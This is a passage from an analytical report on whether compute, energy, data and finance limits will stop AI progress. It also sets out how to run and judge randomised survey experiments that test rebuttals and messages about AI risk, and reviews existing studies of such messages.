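Many of these projects will go ahead later or somewhere else. New York's statewide pause, for example, lasts until July 2027 and applies to large data centres that haven't passed an environmental and economic review. EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026) reports that overall demand is still strong and that Texas could become a new centre for the industry.

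The amount of new AI computing power sold worldwide each quarter was still doubling every nine months in October, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But a typical data centre takes one to two years to build, so most projects that towns blocked in 2026 would have opened in 2027 or 2028. It is therefore too soon to cite this year's growth as proof that local bans don't matter.

### Chips and data

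Chips are scarce as well. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grew 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it rests on indirect evidence, such as how much text Google's systems process.

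The supply of AI computing power is not running out, since it more than triples every year. If demand continues to exceed supply, Epoch AI expects the best AI to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. Such a shortage could barely affect the development of stronger models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Even if the world's total stopped growing, they could in principle expand their use three- to fivefold by outbidding everyone else.

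Text is the input with the clearest limit. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch AI put the whole indexed web at about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as much. Training works best when the model grows in proportion to its data, so 30 times the text supports a model 30 times as large, which takes 30 × 30 = 900 times the computation to train. If the computation used for training grows fourfold a year, companies would reach that level in about five years, around 2029.

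*Slowdown After 2028* combines this limit with the one on hardware to make the strongest version of the sceptical case. It argues that after 2027–2029 the computation used in training will grow three to four times more slowly than now, with no new supply of natural text to help. An expansion as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release could then take another 20 to 25 years.

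If human-written text runs short, companies can also train on images, video, text written by other models, and practice tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, including images, video and repeated use of the same material. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, so the estimate can't settle whether data will be a problem this decade, but it does suggest that sceptics who count only web pages underestimate the supply.

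### Money

The bubble objection has become easier to defend in 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments in the first nine months of the year, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash, which left a free cash flow deficit of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Their capital spending had not exceeded the cash their businesses generated since 2011.

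Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the five have also committed themselves to more than $3 trillion of future spending, including about $1.3 trillion in leases. Some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years, and part of the total is unrelated to data centres. These commitments make a sudden halt less likely, because the companies can't easily withdraw, but they would also make a slump more painful.

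So far lenders have been willing to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. When Anthropic announced this expansion, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and by May 2026 it was running at more than $47 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

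The terms of the loans are less reassuring. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gives similar support to the data centres. Broadcom and Google both profit from the AI boom, so a collapse in demand for AI would hurt them at the same time as the borrower.

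An investment slump would slow construction, perhaps for years, but it wouldn't remove the chips companies have already installed or the methods they have already discovered. Correctly predicting a crash in AI shares therefore doesn't show that AI will stop improving.

### How much efficiency could make up for

Even if one of these limits stopped the growth of computing power altogether, better algorithms and data would still let companies do more with the hardware they have. Researchers measure this as effective computing power, the physical amount multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

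The calculation assumes that the physical computing power available for training stays flat for three years while efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by 90% a year, with an 80% range of 50% to 98%.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computing power after three years |
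|---|---|---|
| 50% (low end) | 2× | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times |
| 90% (best guess) | 10× | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times |
| 98% (high end) | 50× | 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 times |

The book's website quotes an older estimate from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, effective computing power grows about 23-fold in three years. These estimates are too far apart to support a precise forecast, so a campaigner who quotes the thousandfold figure should also give the eightfold one.

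Even at the low figure, progress would continue, but much more slowly than before. If physical computing power had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency twofold, effective computing power was growing eightfold a year. After the freeze, the same eightfold increase would take three years. On the best guess, three years with frozen hardware would produce a little less than two years' worth of growth at the earlier rate.

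A freeze on electricity would be milder than a freeze on computing power. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. At that rate, a company could run about 2.7 times as much computing (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4) on the same electricity after three years, if it could replace all its chips.

The weakest assumption is that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without more hardware. Some improvements help mainly at large scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from companies building bigger models, and that part would fade if they stopped. Researchers also need computing power to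 test new ideas.

Recent experience supports the campaigner's side more. Epoch AI observes that AI's abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. According to its *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. These cases show that AI can improve for a while without larger training runs, though the companies were still adding hardware for other purposes.

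### Whether danger could come first

A campaigner can also grant that a limit is real and reply that AI may become dangerous before reaching it. Neither PauseAI nor the book's website makes this argument about infrastructure. The argument depends on when the limit takes effect. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing on trend until 2030, though nervous investors, strict regulation or shortages of chips or energy might slow them sooner.

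If growth lasts until about 2030, the reply is strong for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's early dates for AGI. But shortages in the 2030s could still postpone AGI if it is as far off as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts, so the reply is weak for anyone who accepts those much later dates. The campaigner therefore has to win the argument about timelines first.

Nobody knows how much computing power dangerous AI would require, so sceptics who feel safe because of a shortage and campaigners who dismiss the shortage are both making assumptions about whether enough will be available. The evidence supports the more modest reply that shortages may delay advanced AI by some years but give little reason to think it will never arrive.

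## How to test whether a rebuttal changes a belief

To test whether a rebuttal works, a campaigner can ask people the same question before and after they read the rebuttal. Suppose 100 people who think advanced AI is far off rate their confidence in that claim at 80 out of 100 on average, and at 72 after reading a rebuttal. Most of that 8-point fall could have happened without the rebuttal.

### What a before-and-after survey cannot rule out

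People's answers vary a little each time they are asked. If a researcher picks participants because they gave high answers, some of them will have answered higher than they usually do, and the group's next answers will tend to be closer to the population average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose the population averages 50, and first and second answers correlate at 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relationship). People who averaged 80 the first time should then average about 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 the second time, even without reading a rebuttal. If their average fell by 8 points after a rebuttal, regression to the mean would account for about 6 of those points. The researcher can avoid most of this by choosing participants with one survey and taking the "before" measurement in a later one.

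The other 2 points could be a demand effect, in which people change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants to hear. Someone who reads about the speed of AI progress and then sees the same question about timelines again can easily guess which answer is wanted. The risk is probably greater when a campaign group surveys visitors to its own website.

When people answer the same question twice, their answers can differ for no particular reason. This noise mostly cancels out in an average, but not in a count of people who changed their minds. If a text has no effect, but 15% of readers report more concern afterward and 15% report less, a campaigner can still truthfully report that 15% became more concerned after reading it.

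In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks and compared their answers before and after reading. Afterward, the readers were less positive about AI's effect on society and somewhat less confident in safety testing, while the result on loss of human control was inconclusive. But the researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of the excerpts. The result on AI's effect on society is more convincing because they asked the same question both times, though a demand effect could still explain part of it.

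Hou and colleagues could have corrected for this. Another 718 people in their experiment read neutral articles about AI and answered the same two sets of questions. If the later questions drew gloomier answers whatever people had read, those groups would have shown the same difference, and the researchers could have subtracted it.

### Random assignment and a placebo text

To make that subtraction fair, the researcher randomly chooses who reads the rebuttal. Regression to the mean, random variation in how people answer a second time, and that day's news then affect both groups equally on average. In the invented example, if the control group fell from 80 to 74 and the rebuttal group from 80 to 72, the rebuttal's effect would be 2 points.

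The control group usually reads a placebo, a text of similar length on an irrelevant subject, because several minutes of reading can change people's answers by boring or tiring them. But the placebo's subject might also affect their answers. An article about the history of data centres might remind people of power shortages, and one about medical uses of AI might make them more hopeful. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2022) found that researchers use placebos inconsistently, and recommended averaging over many texts so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

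Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because only the rebuttal group reads the text that reveals the study's purpose. But these effects are probably small. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling people what the researchers hoped to find did not change the results. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the newer evidence and also conclude that the likely impact is limited.

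The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses another possible explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's result, which is that participants weren't paying attention. If that is right, inattentive participants would also miss much of a rebuttal, and testing it on them would underestimate its effect on someone who reads it properly.

A researcher can measure how much participants change their answers to please her. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes telling some participants, chosen at random, that she hopes for a high answer, and telling others that she hopes for a low one. If these open requests move answers by only 1 point, an unspoken hint is unlikely to explain a 5-point effect of the rebuttal.

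A within-subject design, in which everyone reads both texts in random order and answers a question after each, would be cheaper but works badly for rebuttals, because a rebuttal read first can still affect the second answer. Suppose a rebuttal raises concern by 4 points and the effect lasts for the whole session. By the second question, both halves of the sample will have read the rebuttal and be 4 points more concerned, so the difference between them will be 0. Averaging that with the difference of 4 in the first round gives 2, half the true effect.

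In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive this bias in general form. They endorse such designs when researchers have good reason to think the two texts carry over equally. They show that the usual statistical check for unequal carryover has less power than the test for the effect itself, so passing the check is only weak evidence that carryover is equal.

### Whether to ask the question beforehand

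With random assignment, a researcher can skip the first survey and compare the groups only after the reading. But people start with very different views, and asking for their beliefs beforehand lets the researcher subtract much of that variation. The usual worry about asking first is that people will stick to their first answer, or will read the text with the question in mind.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared the two approaches in six studies and found that asking first generally gave the same results with much more precision. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this on 13,163 American adults and found that measured effects were about 20% smaller when people had answered the question beforehand. Putting more unrelated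 questions between the two answers didn't reduce this difference.

The shrinkage occurred mostly among people who could correctly say whether their answer had changed, which suggests that attentive people try to be consistent. Jordan and colleagues treat this evidence as only tentative, because reading the text also affected who could say this correctly.

Surveying people before they read the rebuttal, as well as after, usually adds enough precision to justify the risk that the first survey influences later answers. In the nine comparisons that resemble a rebuttal test, where different people read different texts, asking first typically cut the standard error (the usual size of the chance error in an estimated effect) by about 41%. A cautious researcher can also randomly assign half of the participants to skip the first survey. Answers from that half are noisier, but the first survey can't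 have influenced them.

### A four-group design

People usually hear a rebuttal after an argument for AI risk and an objection to it, so a comparison with a placebo would mix the effects of all three. A researcher can separate these effects with four groups.

| Group | What people read | Average p(doom) afterwards (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placebo | 20% |
| 2 | Argument for AI risk | 26% |
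| 3 | Argument and objection | 22% |
| 4 | Argument, objection and rebuttal | 25% |

The rebuttal's effect is group 4 minus group 3, or 25 − 22 = 3 points. The objection's damage is group 2 minus group 3, or 26 − 22 = 4 points, so the rebuttal reverses 3 ÷ 4 = 75% of it. Comparing group 4 with the placebo group would give a difference of 5 points and overstate the rebuttal's effect, because group 3 was already 2 points above the placebo group without a rebuttal.

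Comparing groups 2 and 4 helps campaigners decide whether to raise an objection that their audience hasn't mentioned. In this example, people who read the objection and the reply end up 1 point less concerned than people who never saw the objection. If a speaker's only aim is to raise p(doom) and her audience won't hear the objection elsewhere, she would do better to leave it out. If they will hear it anyway, the relevant comparison is with group 3, and she should answer it.

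Group 4 reads the most text, so the shorter versions need neutral padding. Otherwise the researcher can't separate the effect of the reply from the effect of reading more text.

The share repaired is also easy to misread. If an objection lowers p(doom) by half a point and the rebuttal raises it by 1 point, the share repaired is 200%, mostly because the objection did little damage. A share above 100% can also mean that the rebuttal contains a new argument for AI risk and would have raised p(doom) even without the objection.

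The design works best for objections that are new to the reader. People who already believe that AGI is a century away may give similar answers in groups 2 and 3 because they already accept the objection. If so, the share repaired is meaningless, even if the rebuttal persuades them. A researcher can instead recruit only these people and randomly assign each of them the rebuttal or a placebo.

### How many people a test needs

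Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, give a method for calculating the size of a trial that uses first answers to improve precision. For two groups of equal size, it comes to

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ δ²

where:

- n is the number of people in each group.
- 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the text has no effect.
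- 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between first and second answers. Without a first survey, it is set to 0.
- δ (delta) is the smallest effect that the researcher wants to be able to detect.

Effects in this field can be small. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll about arguments for AI risk, found an average rise in p(doom) of 1.3 percentage points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an effect of that size without a first survey takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 1.69, or about 5,800 people per group. If there is a first survey and its answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, this number is multiplied by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which gives about 2,100.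 All four groups together would need about 23,200 people without a first survey and 8,400 with one.

The figure of 2,100 people per group is somewhat too low, because asking people for their belief before the rebuttal also shrinks the effect. If it shrinks by 20%, from 1.3 to 1.04 points, the researcher needs about 3,300 people per group, which is still far fewer than 5,800. Letting half the sample skip the first survey can reveal a much larger distortion, but detecting a difference of only 0.26 points would take well over 100,000 people.

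The formula also gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size can reliably detect, which helps in judging studies that found no effect. On the same assumptions, a study with 300 people per group can reliably detect an effect of about 3.4 points if it has a first survey and 5.7 points if it doesn't. A rebuttal that raised p(doom) by 2 points would often appear to have no effect in such a study.

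Estimating the share of damage repaired takes even more people, because both the numerator and the denominator contain chance errors. With 2,100 people per group and a first survey, the 75% in the invented example would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

### Choosing the question

Asking for a probability can reveal small changes that a worry scale with only a few levels would miss, but a few people who change their answers a lot can shift the average. If one reader in a hundred goes from 10% to 90% and no one else changes their answer, the average rises by 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who reports a change in average p(doom) should therefore also report how many people changed their answers, and compare that number with the control group's.

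The way people enter a probability also affects the results. AI Impacts found that people gave much lower answers with buttons for ranges than with a slider or a text box. Their answers also changed more with a slider, both up and down, perhaps because the same number is hard to hit twice. A button for 5–25% can't record a change from 8% to 20%. Results from different formats are hard to compare, so everyone in an experiment should use the same format.

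Asking readers whether a rebuttal changed their minds is an unreliable test, because they may answer by saying what they already believe. In 2017 a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, and 29% said more likely. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) argue that many of these voters meant that they supported him anyway. Similarly, a reader who was already worried about AI may say that a rebuttal made her more worried, even if it had no effect on her.

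People also fail to notice real changes. In a study by Jordan and colleagues, 39% of participants whose answers had changed described the change correctly, 50% reported no change and 11% reported a change in the opposite direction.

Graham and Coppock suggest asking people for their view now, and then how they would have answered if they hadn't known the information. They compared this method, and asking people directly about change, with randomised experiments. According to the paper's *Errata*, the direct question gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons, and their method did so in 3. A speaker with one audience and no control group could use their method, but it measures how people think the information affected them, and they can be wrong.

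Researchers can measure behaviour by offering participants a real petition to sign or letting them donate part of their payment. These tests need large groups because few people sign or donate. If 5% of the control group and 6% of the rebuttal group sign, a researcher needs about 8,100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A first survey helps less here because participants haven't yet had the chance to sign when they take it.

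### Whether readers' beliefs become more accurate

A rebuttal can make readers reject a false claim by making them doubt everything on the subject. For example, a rebuttal to the claim that AI will run out of electricity could be tested with two statements, a true one that companies have had trouble getting grid connections for data centres, and a false one that power shortages have already stopped AI from improving. Suppose people who read a placebo text rate their belief in the true statement at 70 out of 100 and the false one at 50, while people who read the rebuttal rate them at 60 and 40. A researcher who asked only about the false statement would count the 10-point drop as a success, even though the rebuttal made readers no better at telling the two statements apart.

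*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring discernment, the average rating of true statements minus the average rating of false ones. In this example, discernment is 20 points in both groups, so the rebuttal did not change it. The paper also recommends reporting the ratings of true and false statements separately, because the same change in discernment can come from very different effects on the two.

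A rebuttal that mainly teaches suspicion could leave readers with less accurate beliefs than before, because people may already be too quick to doubt true claims. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined many studies of how people judge news and found that people could tell true from false but erred towards doubting what was true. People may judge claims about AI differently from news headlines.

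A test of beliefs about AI risk needs false statements that favour each side. If every false statement favours the sceptics, a rebuttal that makes readers believe any alarming claim will score well. The researcher should include exaggerations such as "experts agree that AGI will arrive by 2030". The researcher could also ask readers to rate a weak argument for AI risk alongside a strong one, since a good rebuttal shouldn't make the weak argument more convincing.

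Forecasts are unsuitable for this test because nobody can yet check whether "AGI will arrive by 2040" is true. Statements about current facts, or about what a particular group of experts expects, can be checked now.

### Dropout and preregistration

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but people can leave before the end. Suppose 100 people assigned to read the rebuttal would give an average p(doom) of 20%, and ten of them would answer 0%. If the rebuttal annoys those ten and they close the page, the other 90 average 22.2%. The rebuttal would seem to have raised p(doom) by 2.2 points, even though it persuaded no one.

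Researchers can create the same problem by excluding people after they have read the text. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a comprehension test. This removed 12.5% of the people whose text described language models in human-like terms, but 19% of those who read the same material in plainer terms. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read. A safer approach is to check people's attention before assigning the texts, and then try to collect final answers from everyone, including those who stopped reading.

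A first survey makes the study longer and may lead people to quit before they see any text. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the promised gain in precision assumes they don't quit. Dropout at that stage makes the sample smaller and perhaps less typical of the public, but it doesn't make the groups differ from one another.

Researchers can also test many outcomes and report only the favourable ones. If a rebuttal has no effect and a researcher tests five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one will appear to show an effect. Belief, p(doom), concern, policy support and behaviour are related, so the chance for these five would be somewhat lower, but still well above 5%.

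Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the researcher publishes a plan that names the main outcome, the comparison between groups, the number of participants and the rules for excluding anyone. The plan should also give the date of any follow-up survey. Guay and colleagues add that researchers should state in advance how they will weigh true statements against false ones. A campaigner who thinks exaggeration is especially harmful could give more weight to readers' belief in exaggerated claims, if she decides to do so before seeing the results.

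Researchers can still depart from their planned analysis, as long as they disclose the change. Jordan and colleagues ran their planned analysis of whether the distance between questions mattered, found no clear pattern, and reported a simpler analysis with a note explaining the change.

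## Randomised experiments on messages about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to see a reply to objections such as "AGI is decades away" or "the electricity will run out" and then measures their beliefs about AI risk. The closest evidence comes from tests of other messages, such as arguments for AI risk, alarming headlines, forecasts of when AI will take people's jobs, and short texts about AI's electricity use.

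### Arguments with objections attached

One of these tests showed objections to only some participants. AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, polled about 570 Americans over four rounds in 2024. It asked them how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

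AI Impacts presented ten real arguments and one mock argument. It introduced all eleven in the same way, as reasons to think that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the mock argument was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

In the first round, AI Impacts listed unanswered counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. AI Impacts suspected that the counterarguments were responsible and removed them, after which p(doom) rose overall. In the main round, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

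The first round's result is unlikely to be due to chance. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen about once in 80 tries. Chance is even less likely to explain the difference between that round and the main round, where roughly 100 people raised their answers and 75 lowered them.

But AI Impacts did not randomise who saw the counterarguments. It compared different people in different rounds, and these groups may have differed in other ways. The counterarguments are the most plausible cause of the reversal, but only a randomised comparison could confirm it.

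Nobody in the poll read a rebuttal, so even a confirmed effect would show only that unanswered objections make an argument less persuasive. A reader commenting on the poll proposed adding a response to each counterargument. The reader suggested that the response might simply reverse the direction of the change again, or that it might cancel out the counterargument's effect and leave only the effect of the original argument.

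A researcher could tell these explanations apart by giving some people a good reply and others a deliberately weak one. If both replies raised p(doom) equally, people would probably be following whatever they had read last. Nobody seems to have published a test of the reader's proposal.

The poll is also poor evidence that the arguments work. The mock argument about music ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom), so two of the real arguments did worse than a text that gave no reason to worry. The 1.3-point rise is a before-and-after change among people who read real arguments, and AI Impacts did not subtract the change among people who read about music.

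AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and its ranking of the arguments is especially uncertain. With 500 people divided among eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers. For a typical text, about nine of them would have raised their p(doom) and seven would have lowered it, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking.

The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because people use AI to make catastrophic weapons or because events move too fast. The argument from expert opinion came last, possibly because it gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction. The median answer in the poll was 11%, so many readers who trusted the experts had a good reason to lower their own figure. The argument may therefore have persuaded people that the risk was lower than they had thought.

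### Whether a short text changes opinions at all

Much stronger evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans and some Britons. They randomly assigned people to see five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant.

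People who saw the catastrophic headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a 1-to-5 scale, the increase was 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in a second, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a 1-to-10 scale in the second experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range.

The result on the longer scale was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (they had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments). Both results on the shorter scale remained significant, so it is fairly safe to conclude that a very short text can change what people say about AI risk.

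It is less clear which belief changed. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each kind of harm, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that respondents mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A participant could also decide AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect might come from spending a minute thinking about AI, whatever the headlines said.

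Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the Distraction Argument, the objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In one experiment, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction. When they repeated the test with more people, those who saw the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. People in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

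A campaigner can reasonably cite this as evidence about whether the objection is correct, though it covers only what individuals say just after reading. Survey respondents can say they worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so the distraction could happen there without showing up in respondents' ratings.

Many AI experts hold the timing objection. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in AI or study it at graduate level, two-thirds of them academics. Before they read anything, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.2 and AI safety researchers averaged 1.9.

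That 42% is much higher than the 7% of respondents who raised "not yet" in the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, but Field's participants rated a sentence he had written, while the earlier respondents explained themselves in their own words. People may agree with an objection they would not have thought to raise. Field's sample is also unlikely to represent the profession, because only about 10% of the people he invited took part.

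Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four texts that took less than five minutes to read:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, about the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims
- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy about the dangers of several new technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
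- a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction, which served as the baseline.

Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards more concern, but the data were too weak to show that the texts caused the change. Very different texts produced similar responses, so Field suggests that experts hold worldviews that are hard to shift.

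A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people continued past the reading to the last third of the survey, which leaves about 22 per text. If their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect with groups of that size was about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. That is more than twice the effect that Hoes and Gilardi measured on a scale of the same length. Even if Field's experts were as persuadable as the public, his experiment would probably have missed the effect.

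The written comments give more insight into why the texts failed to persuade some people. One participant complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking forever, they would become impossibly small. This criticism applies directly to replies, such as PauseAI's, that go from rapid progress to powerful AI without explaining why progress should continue. A reply written for experts would have to include that explanation.

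Hou and colleagues mainly studied whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. They added articles about catastrophic risk, labelled "Doomsday", to check that one reading session could change opinion at all, which was similar to the purpose of Field's texts. The articles apparently did change opinion. By the researchers' calculation, the answers on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if average opinion had changed than if it had not. This rules out chance, but participants may still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect).

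Their main comparison was properly randomised and used the neutral articles, which were about either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos. For example, one version of an article referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other.

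Someone writing a rebuttal can therefore probably worry less about whether to say that AI "thinks" than about what the rebuttal claims. This might not apply to replies to people who believe AI is only a tool and can't have aims of its own. The human-like wording is part of what they dispute, and the neutral articles did not test that.

### Messages that people find compelling

Campaigners often choose between messages by asking people which ones they like best. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

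Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

They have a stake in the question, because they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation and their paper argues for a particular way to do so. They don't dismiss the risk of extinction, and they hope people worried about jobs and children will win rules, such as compulsory safety testing, that also make a catastrophe less likely. They also give psychological reasons to expect messages about extinction to fail, for instance that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental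 evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

Their method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changes a belief. Participants had to pick the most and least compelling of the four messages on the screen, even if they found all of them convincing or all of them silly. The last-place result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about catastrophe make people take the risk more seriously.

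Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental-health message, in which an AI therapist made somebody doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. People chose the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. The three existential-risk messages did poorly in enough groups to make their low ranking believable, but other messages about existential risk might have done better.

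The AI Impacts poll gives another reason not to rely on such ratings. Its mock argument about music was rated the third most compelling of the eleven arguments but ranked third from last at raising p(doom). Participants may have meant that they found it easy to believe AI will make music. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

A more recent test, reported in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), looked at who delivers the warning. It used two rounds of dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment. In the first round, people heard the argument that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

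This result matters for ControlAI because its suggested answers rely on statements by the heads of AI companies, which may work for only part of the audience. But the result doesn't show whether conservatives distrusted the three executives or the warning itself. To find out, a researcher would have to randomly assign listeners to hear the same warning attributed to different people.

Engagious also found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, which fits Quinnipiac's result on safety standards.

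### Forecasts of early and late dates

The experiment most relevant to the objection "it is decades away" is about jobs. In March 2024 Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three texts, in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. Each text gave a different date for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060.

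Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). This does not fit the idea that people worry more about dangers that seem close, which would have made those who read "2026" the most worried. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but their views on policy were no different.

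UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a longer account for the general public, reports in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and in another that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. Because of this inconsistency, the abstract is safer to rely on. Even if only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect, that would not show that it worried people more than the 2026 forecast did. With about 610 people per group, chance could easily put one forecast's effect just above the threshold for significance and another's just below it.

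Bringing the date forward by 34 years made no clear difference to concern, but many readers may not have believed the earlier date. UC Merced reports that they expected automation only somewhat sooner, and quotes Menon and Zhang as saying that people don't dramatically revise their expectations. If the texts barely changed when people thought AI would arrive, the experiment can't show whether a reply about timelines would raise concern in someone who believed it.

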